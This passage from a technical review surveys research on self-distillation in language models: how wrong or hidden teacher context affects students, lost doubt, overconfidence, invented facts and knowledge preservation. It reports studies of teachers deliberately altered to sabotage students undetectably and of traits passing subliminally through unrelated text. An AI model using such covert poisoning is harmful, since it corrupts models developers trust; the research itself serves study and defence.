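| An incorrect solution | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The correct solution with a wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A correct solution to another problem | 0.34 | 0.63 |

An incorrect solution pushed the student in nearly the same direction as a second correct one, and by about the same amount. The average KL divergence on image problems was 0.16 with the incorrect solution and 0.15 with the correct one, and on text problems it was 0.19 with both. Replacing only the final answer barely changed the update.

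The differences were larger near the end of the response. On image problems, the similarity for an incorrect solution dropped to 0.67 over the last tenth of the tokens, compared with 0.74 for a second correct solution. The final answer made up 2.3% of the tokens in image problems and 0.7% in text problems. A student that learns by copying has to reproduce the expert's faulty last steps, while on-policy training gives most of the student's tokens almost the same target whether the expert's answer was right or wrong.

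### How far this result reaches

Every incorrect solution in the experiment came from a problem that the expert could also solve, so many were probably near misses, such as a solution with seventeen correct steps before its first error. Radevski and colleagues did not train on problems that the expert never solved, where the whole approach might be mistaken. They also point out that they tested only mathematics, on 4-billion-parameter models from one family, and that the cosine measurements apply to the start of training.

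The wrong answers also had few chances to affect training. The researchers stopped each training response after 1,024 tokens, and 69% of responses reached that limit before stating an answer. They mention this as a limitation of the text experiments in particular. In those experiments, much of the signal came from the teacher's prompt format rather than the solution, and a solution to an unrelated problem produced about half as much signal as the right one. The researchers also capped each term of the divergence at 0.05 in the text runs, which limited how much a confident wrong answer could contribute to the loss.

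Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a second set of measurements with wrong answers in *Can We Trust the Teacher?* They stored one Qwen3-4B response to each of 90 AIME problems, about 1.1 million tokens in all, and scored the responses with different hints in the prompt. The wrong hint gave an arbitrary false number as "the correct final answer". They counted how often the most likely next token differed between a model trained by on-policy self-distillation and the larger Qwen3-32B. It differed at 12.16% of positions with the right answer in the prompt and at 12.15% with the wrong one.

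These figures are limited evidence of robustness. Qwen3-32B received the same wrong answer, so the disagreement would not have changed if the hint had misled both models equally. The final answer is also a tiny part of the responses, which averaged about 12,200 tokens. The wrong answers appeared only in scoring, so no student trained on them.

In a biography, the false tokens may be the very details the student is supposed to learn. This is an inference from how the loss works, not an experimental finding. A wrong mathematical solution can still contain a useful method, but a biography with invented dates, employers and prizes has no correct reasoning behind those details. The earlier steps of a calculation also limit what can follow, whereas little in a sentence about an obscure chemist determines her birth year. If the student gives "1874" a probability of 0.02 and a teacher that has read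 a false article gives it 0.90, the push is +0.88, compared with +0.98 in copying. Such tokens would also account for much of the loss, because the teacher and student disagree most on them.

An on-policy student can learn facts from the teacher's context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' knowledge experiment, the student reached 89% strict accuracy when the teacher's context contained both an article and a worked answer, and 75% when it contained only the article. If a false article influenced the teacher's answers as much, the student would presumably learn its falsehoods in the same way.

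However, on-policy training can be a slow way to teach facts of any kind. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found it consistently weaker than off-policy training on two sets of questions about documents. The paper's controlled tests use random codes that the model can't have seen before, and these illustrate one likely reason for the difference. Once the student has written a wrong first character, the teacher's next targets continue a code that is already wrong. The student may have to learn the start of the code before the teacher can teach it the rest.

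*RoCo-ACE* (2026) addresses the related problem that the student's response may leave out facts it should learn. It adds an ordinary copying loss on key facts from a reference answer, with more weight on those that the response omits or barely supports. This makes the student more likely to learn those facts, but it would also make the student more likely to learn any errors in the reference.

On-policy training may therefore resist false facts partly because it resists new facts. A good test would need documents that are false, coherent and contrary to what the student believes. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes such a collection, made to study how training overwrites existing beliefs. Encyclopedia-style pages are first drafted to reflect what the student model believes, including its mistakes. A language model then replaces names, dates and numbers with plausible alternatives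 that stay consistent throughout the page, so the replacements contradict the student's beliefs and not just the encyclopedia.

### A correct prompt does not make every target correct

The teacher can also favour an error that isn't in its prompt. In one example from Li, Cao and colleagues, the student rewrites the angle 23π/14 as 2π − π/14 instead of 2π − 5π/14. The model trained by on-policy self-distillation had the correct final answer in its prompt, but it still gave the tokens of the mistaken passage slightly higher probability than the original model did without the answer, by an average of 0.005 in log probability. In another example, it lowered the log probability of a correct simplification, (5 + 10i)/5 = 1 + 2i, by an average of 0.067. Both examples were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

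They explain the problem by comparing the teacher with an ideal judge. Let V be the student's chance, before it takes a step, of eventually reaching the right answer, and let Q be its chance after the step. An ideal training signal for the step would be log(Q/V), which is positive if the step raises that chance and negative if it lowers it. The actual signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the step minus the logarithm of the student's, and it can have the opposite sign from the ideal signal.

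In the paper's numerical example, the student chooses between two steps with equal probability. One leads to success 80% of the time and the other 20%, so V, the average chance of success, is 0.5. The ideal judge would raise the probability of the better step from 0.5 to 0.8. A teacher might give that step a probability of 0.9 under one wording of its prompt and 0.3 under another, even though both wordings contain the same information. With the second wording, the student would learn to choose the better step less often.

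Larger teachers make such mistakes too. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary distillation, with a separate teacher of 8 to 32 billion parameters and no extra context. They sampled sixteen responses per prompt from a smaller student and compared the distillation loss on correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. The incorrect response had the lower loss on about 22% to 66% of prompts, depending on the task and the models.

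A bigger teacher helped only a little. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the share was 59.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and 65.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The measure adds up differences over a whole response, so the response's length may affect the result as well as whether the response is true.

Zhan and colleagues also argue that a teacher can pass on overconfidence. They used reinforcement learning to make some teachers hard to learn from without reducing the teachers' accuracy. An altered Gemma teacher scored 79.1% on CommonsenseQA, and the original scored 78.6%. Distillation from altered Gemma teachers lowered a smaller Gemma student's score from 68.9% to 27.6%. A teacher's score is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn from its probabilities.

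Many of the damaged students' answers were fluent but false, especially when a question required a fact the student did not know. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation then passed the habit on to the students. This remains a hypothesis, because their evidence comes from students of deliberately altered teachers and they did not isolate overconfidence from the other changes to those teachers.

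In another kind of failure, some students reached the right answer, started checking it unnecessarily and then switched to a wrong one. This failure does not seem to come from the teacher, which kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases when it continued from the same text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests that checking the teacher's text for false statements may not be enough. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises it, a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The student trains only on these numbers, yet it sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. If the teacher and student are copies of one model, this is off-policy self-distillation with the instruction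 about cats as privileged context.

According to Cloud and colleagues, a shared starting model makes such transfer easier. A short calculation shows why it could. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is proportional to

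Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, Δ is not small and the argument fails. It also covers only teachers whose weights differ from the student's, such as a moving-average teacher. When the two differ only in their prompts, Δ is zero and the trait has to pass through the effect of the prompt on the text.

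Researchers have reported the effect in several models, including GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is and, as its title indicates, attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the full network. Radevski and colleagues also used LoRA in their experiments.

The experiment tests a behavioural trait, so its result is not evidence that particular false beliefs spread through unrelated text. A liking for cats can influence answers to many prompts, whereas a wrong birth year matters only when someone asks for it. A general disposition, such as a readiness to guess, is more like the traits that did transfer.

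## How can a teacher that is right train a student to make things up?

A teacher with a correct document in its prompt can take a fact from it, but the student has to match the teacher's answer without seeing the document. When the question alone does not determine the answer, the student can learn to give the right kind of answer without learning the correct one. Radevski and colleagues compared correct context with incorrect context, but this problem can arise even when every sentence in the context is true.

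### Two birth years

Suppose the training questions ask for the birth years of obscure people whom the student can't tell apart. The correct year is 1931 for half of them and 1934 for the other half, and the teacher's prompt always contains a document that states it. *GATES* (2026) describes a real set-up of this kind, in which one model answers questions with a document in its prompt and learns to answer them without it. Before training, the student in the example answers "I don't know" 70% of the time and gives each year 15% of the time. The numbers are invented, and each answer counts as one token.

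The teacher has the document in its prompt, so it gives the correct year a probability close to 1. The push on each answer is the teacher's probability minus the student's.

| Answer | Student before training | Push when the document gives 1931 | Push when it gives 1934 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| "1931" | 0.15 | +0.85 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
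| "1934" | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.85 | +0.35 |

The documents give different years, so their effects on the probability of each year partly cancel. But every document leads the teacher to name some year, so they all make the student less likely to say "I don't know". Training settles when the student gives each year a probability of 0.5 and never declines to answer. Correct and false answers each rise from 15% to 50% of the total. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show a large improvement.

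*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that, with forward KL, a student without the hidden context can do no better than output the average of the teacher's distributions. Reverse KL leads to their geometric mean instead, rescaled to sum to one, but the student still rarely says "I don't know". If the teacher gives the documented year a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each, the student says "I don't know" 1% of the time with forward KL and about 5% with reverse KL.

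The student's probabilities still show its ignorance, because they are evenly split between the two years. A single response does not, because it contains one year, stated as plainly as the teacher would state it. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum about models that imitate human experts, explains this with the identity

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

where x is the expert's behaviour and h is a fact that the expert knows and the model does not. Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing h and then behaving as if one had observed it. The essay calls this a silent failure, since the model gives no sign that it had to guess.

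### When the student memorises the fact

If the same person comes up often enough in training, the student can learn to connect the name with the year. It then has the information the teacher had and no longer has to guess the year. In Shenfeld and colleagues' knowledge experiment, the student learned to answer most questions about natural disasters in 2025, though it could answer none of them before training. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) studies memorisation in isolation by training Qwen3-4B for 200 passes on groups of eight invented facts. The facts consist of made-up words, and no word appears in more than one fact.

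Each memorised year helps with only one person, but the habit of naming a year applies to every question of the same form. The student may therefore start naming years before it has memorised them, and may keep guessing about people who are not in the training documents. This is an inference from the loss. Testing it would require asking about people absent from the training documents and counting how often the model still declines to answer. The questions used by Shenfeld and colleagues don't test this, because they all depended on events in the training articles.

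On-policy training could make the student guess for longer. According to *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, on-policy training is least efficient where the document adds the most information that the student can't infer on its own.

### The imitation gap in simulated robots

Robotics researchers had met the same problem some years earlier. They often train a navigating agent to imitate a teacher that has the full map, while the agent sees only its surroundings. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that such an agent learns the average of the teacher's choices across all the situations that look the same to it. They call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and this average the imitation gap.

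One of their examples has four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1, but the agent must enter a fixed code that it can only discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes at random in every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. An agent that imitates the teacher opens one of those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, although it could learn the code and then get 1 every time. The coded door is like "I don't know" in the birth-year example, because it is the safe choice for an agent without the information and the teacher never needs it.

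A teacher that is always right can also teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this for a task in which the student writes a string of random bits, which is correct only if all the bits are the same. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished response and predicts that bit at every position, so its own responses are always correct. Before the student writes each bit, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's average target is a probability of 0.5 for each value, which the student already outputs. With ten-bit strings, the student still succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. In the birth-year example, the average target does change the student, because the teacher's answers all name a year.

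### Less expressed doubt in mathematics

Most experiments on the information gap use mathematics problems and count how often a model expresses doubt while it works. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how extra context changes the teacher's writing. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long "thinking" passage before its answer, and chose 100 problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. They counted ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Dividing their word counts by the average lengths gives the last column.

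| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its thinking passage | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The next experiment used off-policy self-distillation, training the model on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in its prompt. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, an easier set. Training on 800 correct responses written without the solution left the two scores at 51.0% and 90.9%. The answers in both sets were correct, so false answers can't explain the difference. But the responses written with the solution were about a sixth as long, so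 the student may have learned to leave out useful steps as well as expressions of doubt.

For the on-policy tests, Kim and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, and compared it with GRPO, which rewards correct final answers. They used about 14,000 training problems, none of which appeared in the tests. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation with the full solution lowered accuracy by about 40% on the same test and by about 15% on AMC23, another competition. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its thinking passage. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode also lost accuracy on the unseen problems with self-distillation but stayed roughly stable with GRPO.

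To test the cause more directly, they ran GRPO again and penalised the ten doubt words, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is reasonable evidence that discouraging expressed doubt causes some of the damage. The effect may have been smaller because the list leaves out other ways of expressing doubt.

### Five thinking models

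In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in five models that reason at length before answering. They trained each model on 15,000 math problems, putting the full solution to each in the teacher's prompt, then tested it on 90 competition problems with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
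|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

Robert and Qader warn that changing the random seed can move a model's score on such small tests by as much as fifteen points. Averaging 16 attempts on three competitions reduces this noise, and scores fell with all three seeds when the training was repeated. However, the only model from outside the Qwen family lost less than a point, so the size of the effect in other model families is uncertain.

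A comparison with a larger teacher indicates that the hidden solution causes the harm, rather than on-policy training itself. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its teacher was Qwen3-8B with the same prompt as the student. When Kaur and colleagues added a solution to the larger teacher's prompt, the student's score fell to 35.0%. The score was lowest, at 30.8%, when the teacher was a copy of the student with the solution in its prompt.

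The harm also depended on how long the responses could be. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did at least as well as the originals. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did only as well or worse, and their responses were much shorter. The teacher also wrote short responses, but it still solved the problems because it had the solution. The students learned to write short responses more reliably than they learned to solve the problems.

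Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, however, the benefit did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of context, and OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse under every condition tested. The amount of hidden information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the loss penalises "Wait"

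Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain the loss of doubt from the formula for the training signal. For a token y that the student has written after the text h, the reverse-KL signal is

u = log π(y | x, c, h) − log π(y | x, h) = PMI(y; c | x, h)

where π is the model's probability, x is the question and c is the hidden context. This is the internal reward that Shenfeld and colleagues derived. Because teacher and student are the same network, it is also the pointwise mutual information between the token and the context, a measure of how much more likely the token becomes once the context is in the prompt. A positive u raises the token's probability and a negative u lowers it.

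For example, suppose a student in the middle of a problem gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20, and a teacher with the solution in its prompt gives it 0.02. Then u is log(0.02/0.20), or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the student gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.40, u is +1.4 and training makes that word more likely.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues found by measurement that words of doubt had a negative u. The formula does not imply this, since it holds for any context. In responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to problems from the 2025 AIME, "Given", "holds" and "succeeds" had large positive values, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" had large negative ones. Kaur and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scored one response with two teachers. In a response that ended with a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution penalised "But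 wait", where the student began to reconsider. In a response that reached the right answer, it gave one "but" a value of −12.7.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues found that adding self-distillation to GRPO lowered accuracy in all five models they tested, in some by a large amount. Qwen3-8B averaged 22.7% over five benchmarks before training, 57.4% with GRPO alone and 30.6% with both. Even with self-distillation added, four of the five models scored higher than before training.

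Counts of doubt words are a less reliable sign of harm than this account suggests. Kaur and colleagues found that hedging words fell only from 3.79 to 3.62 per 1,000 tokens across their five models, and they say they have not shown that this caused the loss of accuracy. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that doubt words fell sharply in Qwen3-8B, but in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B uses of "Wait" rose from about 34,000 to 83,000. Accuracy fell in both models, so repeating "Wait" did not help the second model reason.

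### From lost doubt to invented facts

These results are only indirect evidence about factual hallucination. In mathematics, "wait" often comes before the model rechecks a step it can work out again. Rechecking can't recover a birth year the model never learned, so the useful response there is to decline. The mathematics tests give no credit for declining, and a model that writes "maybe" less often in a proof might still say "I don't know" when asked about an obscure chemist. The invented facts that Zhan and colleagues observed do not settle the question either, because their teachers had no hidden context.

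Stated confidence is closer to the factual case. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to give a confidence score with each answer to science questions and tool-use tasks. A teacher with the answer in its prompt has good reason to give a score near 100%, and the student learns to give the same score without seeing the answer. On science questions, training with the method of Shenfeld and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, so the gap narrowed from 59 points to 48. Confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and training method, but accuracy rose more, and most of the models' overconfidence was there before training.

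Sometimes the student mentions the context it lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students with no document in their prompts began some answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...". *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports students that referred to "the given solution" when they had only the question. These small fabrications show that a student can learn to write as if it had a source. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed them by leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss, which they call a heuristic fix. This does not necessarily change any unsupported claims later in the response.

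### When less hedging helps

On narrow tasks, though, a model may do better with less hedging. Hübotter and colleagues reported that self-distillation gave higher accuracy than GRPO, with much shorter responses, on science questions, tool use and programming. A thinking model can benefit too. Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its average response shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered its accuracy to 23.5%.

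Kim and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to task coverage, the range of problems a model must handle. The chemistry set in the successful experiments has 2,400 questions of six types, and the test questions come from the same six. The programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. A model that is repeatedly given the same kind of problem has less need to consider alternatives.

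To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter responses began to keep its training score below GRPO's. But on unseen competition problems, the smallest training sets lowered accuracy the most, and even training on the full set of 14,000 problems left the model less accurate than it was at the start. The reply therefore holds for tasks that closely resemble the training set, but it offers little reassurance to a developer who trains on a narrow set and then releases the model for general use.

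### Changing what the teacher sees

The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less of the solution. Kim and colleagues reduced the harm by removing the thinking passage from the solution, and Kaur and colleagues reduced it by supplying only the final answer. Neither change removed the harm entirely.

Another option is to show the teacher a hint instead of the full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each solution as the name of a method, a general framing of the problem or just the problem's category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solutions. The best kind of hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the full solution worked best for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. These figures come from a single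 run, using the best checkpoint for each benchmark. Tian and colleagues retested two kinds of hint over three runs, and these gained an average of 0.3 to 1.0 points for the two larger students.

Some of Tian and colleagues' results don't fit the explanation that hidden solutions lower accuracy by suppressing doubt. Every student trained with full solutions still scored well above its untrained score, and at the two larger sizes these students backtracked more often than those trained with hints. The results may differ from those of Kaur and colleagues because Tian and colleagues' students wrote their training responses with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed about the same (59.1% before, 59.0% after).

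Shen, Tong and colleagues instead subtract the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. They run the model a third time with the solution in its prompt but without the question, and build the target

P(v) ∝ P₀(v) · ( q(v) / r(v) )^(1/β)

where P₀ is the original model's probability for token v given only the question, q is the usual teacher's probability, r is the probability from the solution without the question, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the solution makes a token likely whether or not the question is there, q and r are about equal and the target stays near P₀. They report gains over both the original model and ordinary self-distillation for four thinking models. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) makes a related correction by subtracting what the teacher would favour if the same feedback came with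 unrelated questions.

In the birth-year example, a document that gives 1931 would make "1931" likely with or without the question, so the subtraction would mostly preserve the student's "I don't know", but it would also stop the student from learning the year. A hint that leaves out the year would have much the same result.

Two further remedies need a score from outside the model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign of u, so that training encourages the words that the solution makes less likely, while GRPO's reward still favors correct answers. This beat GRPO alone by 2.1 to 11.5 points in their five models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues keep the teacher's guidance on the answer but replace the confidence score. They check several of the student's attempts at the question and train it to state the share that were correct. On science questions, with Shenfeld and colleagues' method,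 this lowered Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 97% to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy. With SDPO, stated confidence ended at 77%, about 3 points below its accuracy.

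## Can self-distillation reduce hallucination?

Self-distillation can reduce hallucination compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which often damages facts the model had already learned. In the clearest example, the teacher is an earlier copy of the model and is given the same prompt as the student, so the student isn't trained to guess at information it can't see. This teacher helps the student keep its old answers while it learns new ones. A teacher that is given an accurate document can also add facts. Neither method lets the model detect errors in what it has already learned.

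### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts across ten versions of the prompt. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and tested the model on other questions.

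The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy fell as it learned them. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Here accuracy is a percentage, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all.

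Stopping early therefore avoids most of the damage. The unknown examples had almost no effect when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but they had a large effect after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions about its best-known facts at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes related work from the same year, in which Kang and colleagues found that models tend to hallucinate on unfamiliar questions and proposed teaching models to decline such questions or answer them in less detail.

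### Training on the model's own text

If unfamiliar content causes the damage, developers could train the model on text it has written itself. Lin and colleagues tried this by training Llama 2 7B to write biographies. They trained one version on biographies of 500 people, which the model had written from memory, and another on biographies it had written with retrieved documents in its prompt. The second method is off-policy self-distillation with the documents as privileged context. They scored the results with FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into small claims and checks each against a reference.

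| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Copying biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| Copying biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 23.5% | 34.9 |
| Preferring its own higher-scoring biographies to lower-scoring ones | 41.6% | 20.7 |

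With documents in its prompt, the untrained model reached 55.4%. This made it a much more accurate teacher than the student, but copying it still made the student less accurate. This is direct evidence that a better-informed teacher can increase false claims in long factual text. Lin and colleagues argue that human-written responses carry the same risk, because they also contain facts the model doesn't know.

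Training the model on text it had written from memory did less harm but did not make it more accurate than the untrained model. Accuracy rose only in the last version, which used FActScore to select the preferred biographies from those the model wrote. FActScore checks claims against outside text, so it is an external reward.

The full FLAME method trains a 70-billion-parameter model on its own text for instructions that call for facts and on human responses for the rest. It then adds a preference stage that includes a retrieval-based factuality score. Lin and colleagues report a gain of 5.6 points on biographies over the standard procedure, but much of it may come from the factuality score, which relies on information from outside the model.

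Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME and confirmed that it improves biographies, but did not confirm that it does not reduce helpfulness. They also applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no improvement. Under a different claim-checking measure, search results supported 35.1% of the model's biography claims before FLAME training and 33.8% after, a difference that was not significant. They trained each method only once, using LoRA. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less damage for FLAME to prevent.

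### Anchoring the student to an earlier snapshot

Kaplan and colleagues used the model's own probabilities, rather than its own text, to protect what it knew. They divided short factual questions into three sets, using a method like that of Gekhman and colleagues:

- known facts, which the model always answered correctly and which they included in training (8,000 questions);
- new facts, which the model never answered correctly and which they also included (8,000 questions);
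- held-out facts, which the model always answered correctly and which they kept for testing.

They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. The student then trained on known and new facts together with the loss

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ; θ₁)

where θ₁ stands for the teacher's weights. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct answers. The second is the forward KL from teacher to student at each token of the training text, and λ, which they set to 1, controls its strength. Neither model writes anything during training.

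A short calculation shows how the student can learn a new fact while the teacher holds it back. For a single answer token, and with the distillation temperature at 1, the loss is lowest when

p(v) = ( 1[v is correct] + λ q(v) ) / (1 + λ)

where p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities, as before, and the square bracket is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer 0.02 and a false one 0.60. With λ = 1, the student's targets are 0.51 and 0.30, so the correct answer becomes the most likely one. (Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact numbers.)

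The main results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on held-out facts peaked at about 93% early in ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from the snapshot's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
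| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on held-out facts by about 15 points. Self-distillation lowered it by about 2, and the model still learned almost as much. Freezing everything except the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, protected the old facts slightly better, but the model learned practically none of the new ones. That suits a developer who wants to teach only a format or style. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Their scores were 11 to 12 points lower after ordinary fine-tuning than after training on known facts alone, and 2 to 3 points lower after self-distillation.

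The snapshot taken after one pass worked best as the teacher, and each later one protected the held-out facts less well. Later snapshots have already lost some facts, so this decline is consistent with the student inheriting its teacher's gaps. With the original model as teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and scored lowest on held-out facts, perhaps because that teacher had not learned the question format.

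Kaplan and colleagues also tested the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts are scattered through ordinary instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to reference ones, self-distillation scored 52.3% and ordinary fine-tuning 50.5%, a difference within the test's noise. Training only the attention layers gave 86.0% accuracy on the held-out facts but 47.2% on AlpacaEval.

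The Alpaca result is less decisive than the controlled one. The factual test had only 229 questions, so each answer changes the score by about 0.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 86.9% after three passes, higher than self-distillation at any point, although its score fell in the last two passes. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning at its peak would therefore have worked as well as self-distillation on this dataset.

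### Why learning one fact damages another

Fine-tuning on new facts could damage old ones by exhausting the model's capacity, or by teaching it a general habit of answering even when it lacks the relevant fact. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that learning a new fact disturbs old facts about things the network represents similarly.

To test this, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them. With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 points for the random labels. If the model had run out of capacity, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

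Partly realistic names caused an intermediate amount of damage. For each kind of name, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, then trained the model on 10,000 facts.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
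| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector k (its key), each answer has a vector u, and one matrix W stores the links between them. The score of answer y for subject x is uᵧᵀ W kₓ. A small training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

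η ⟨uᵧ, uₐ − ū⟩ · ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects.

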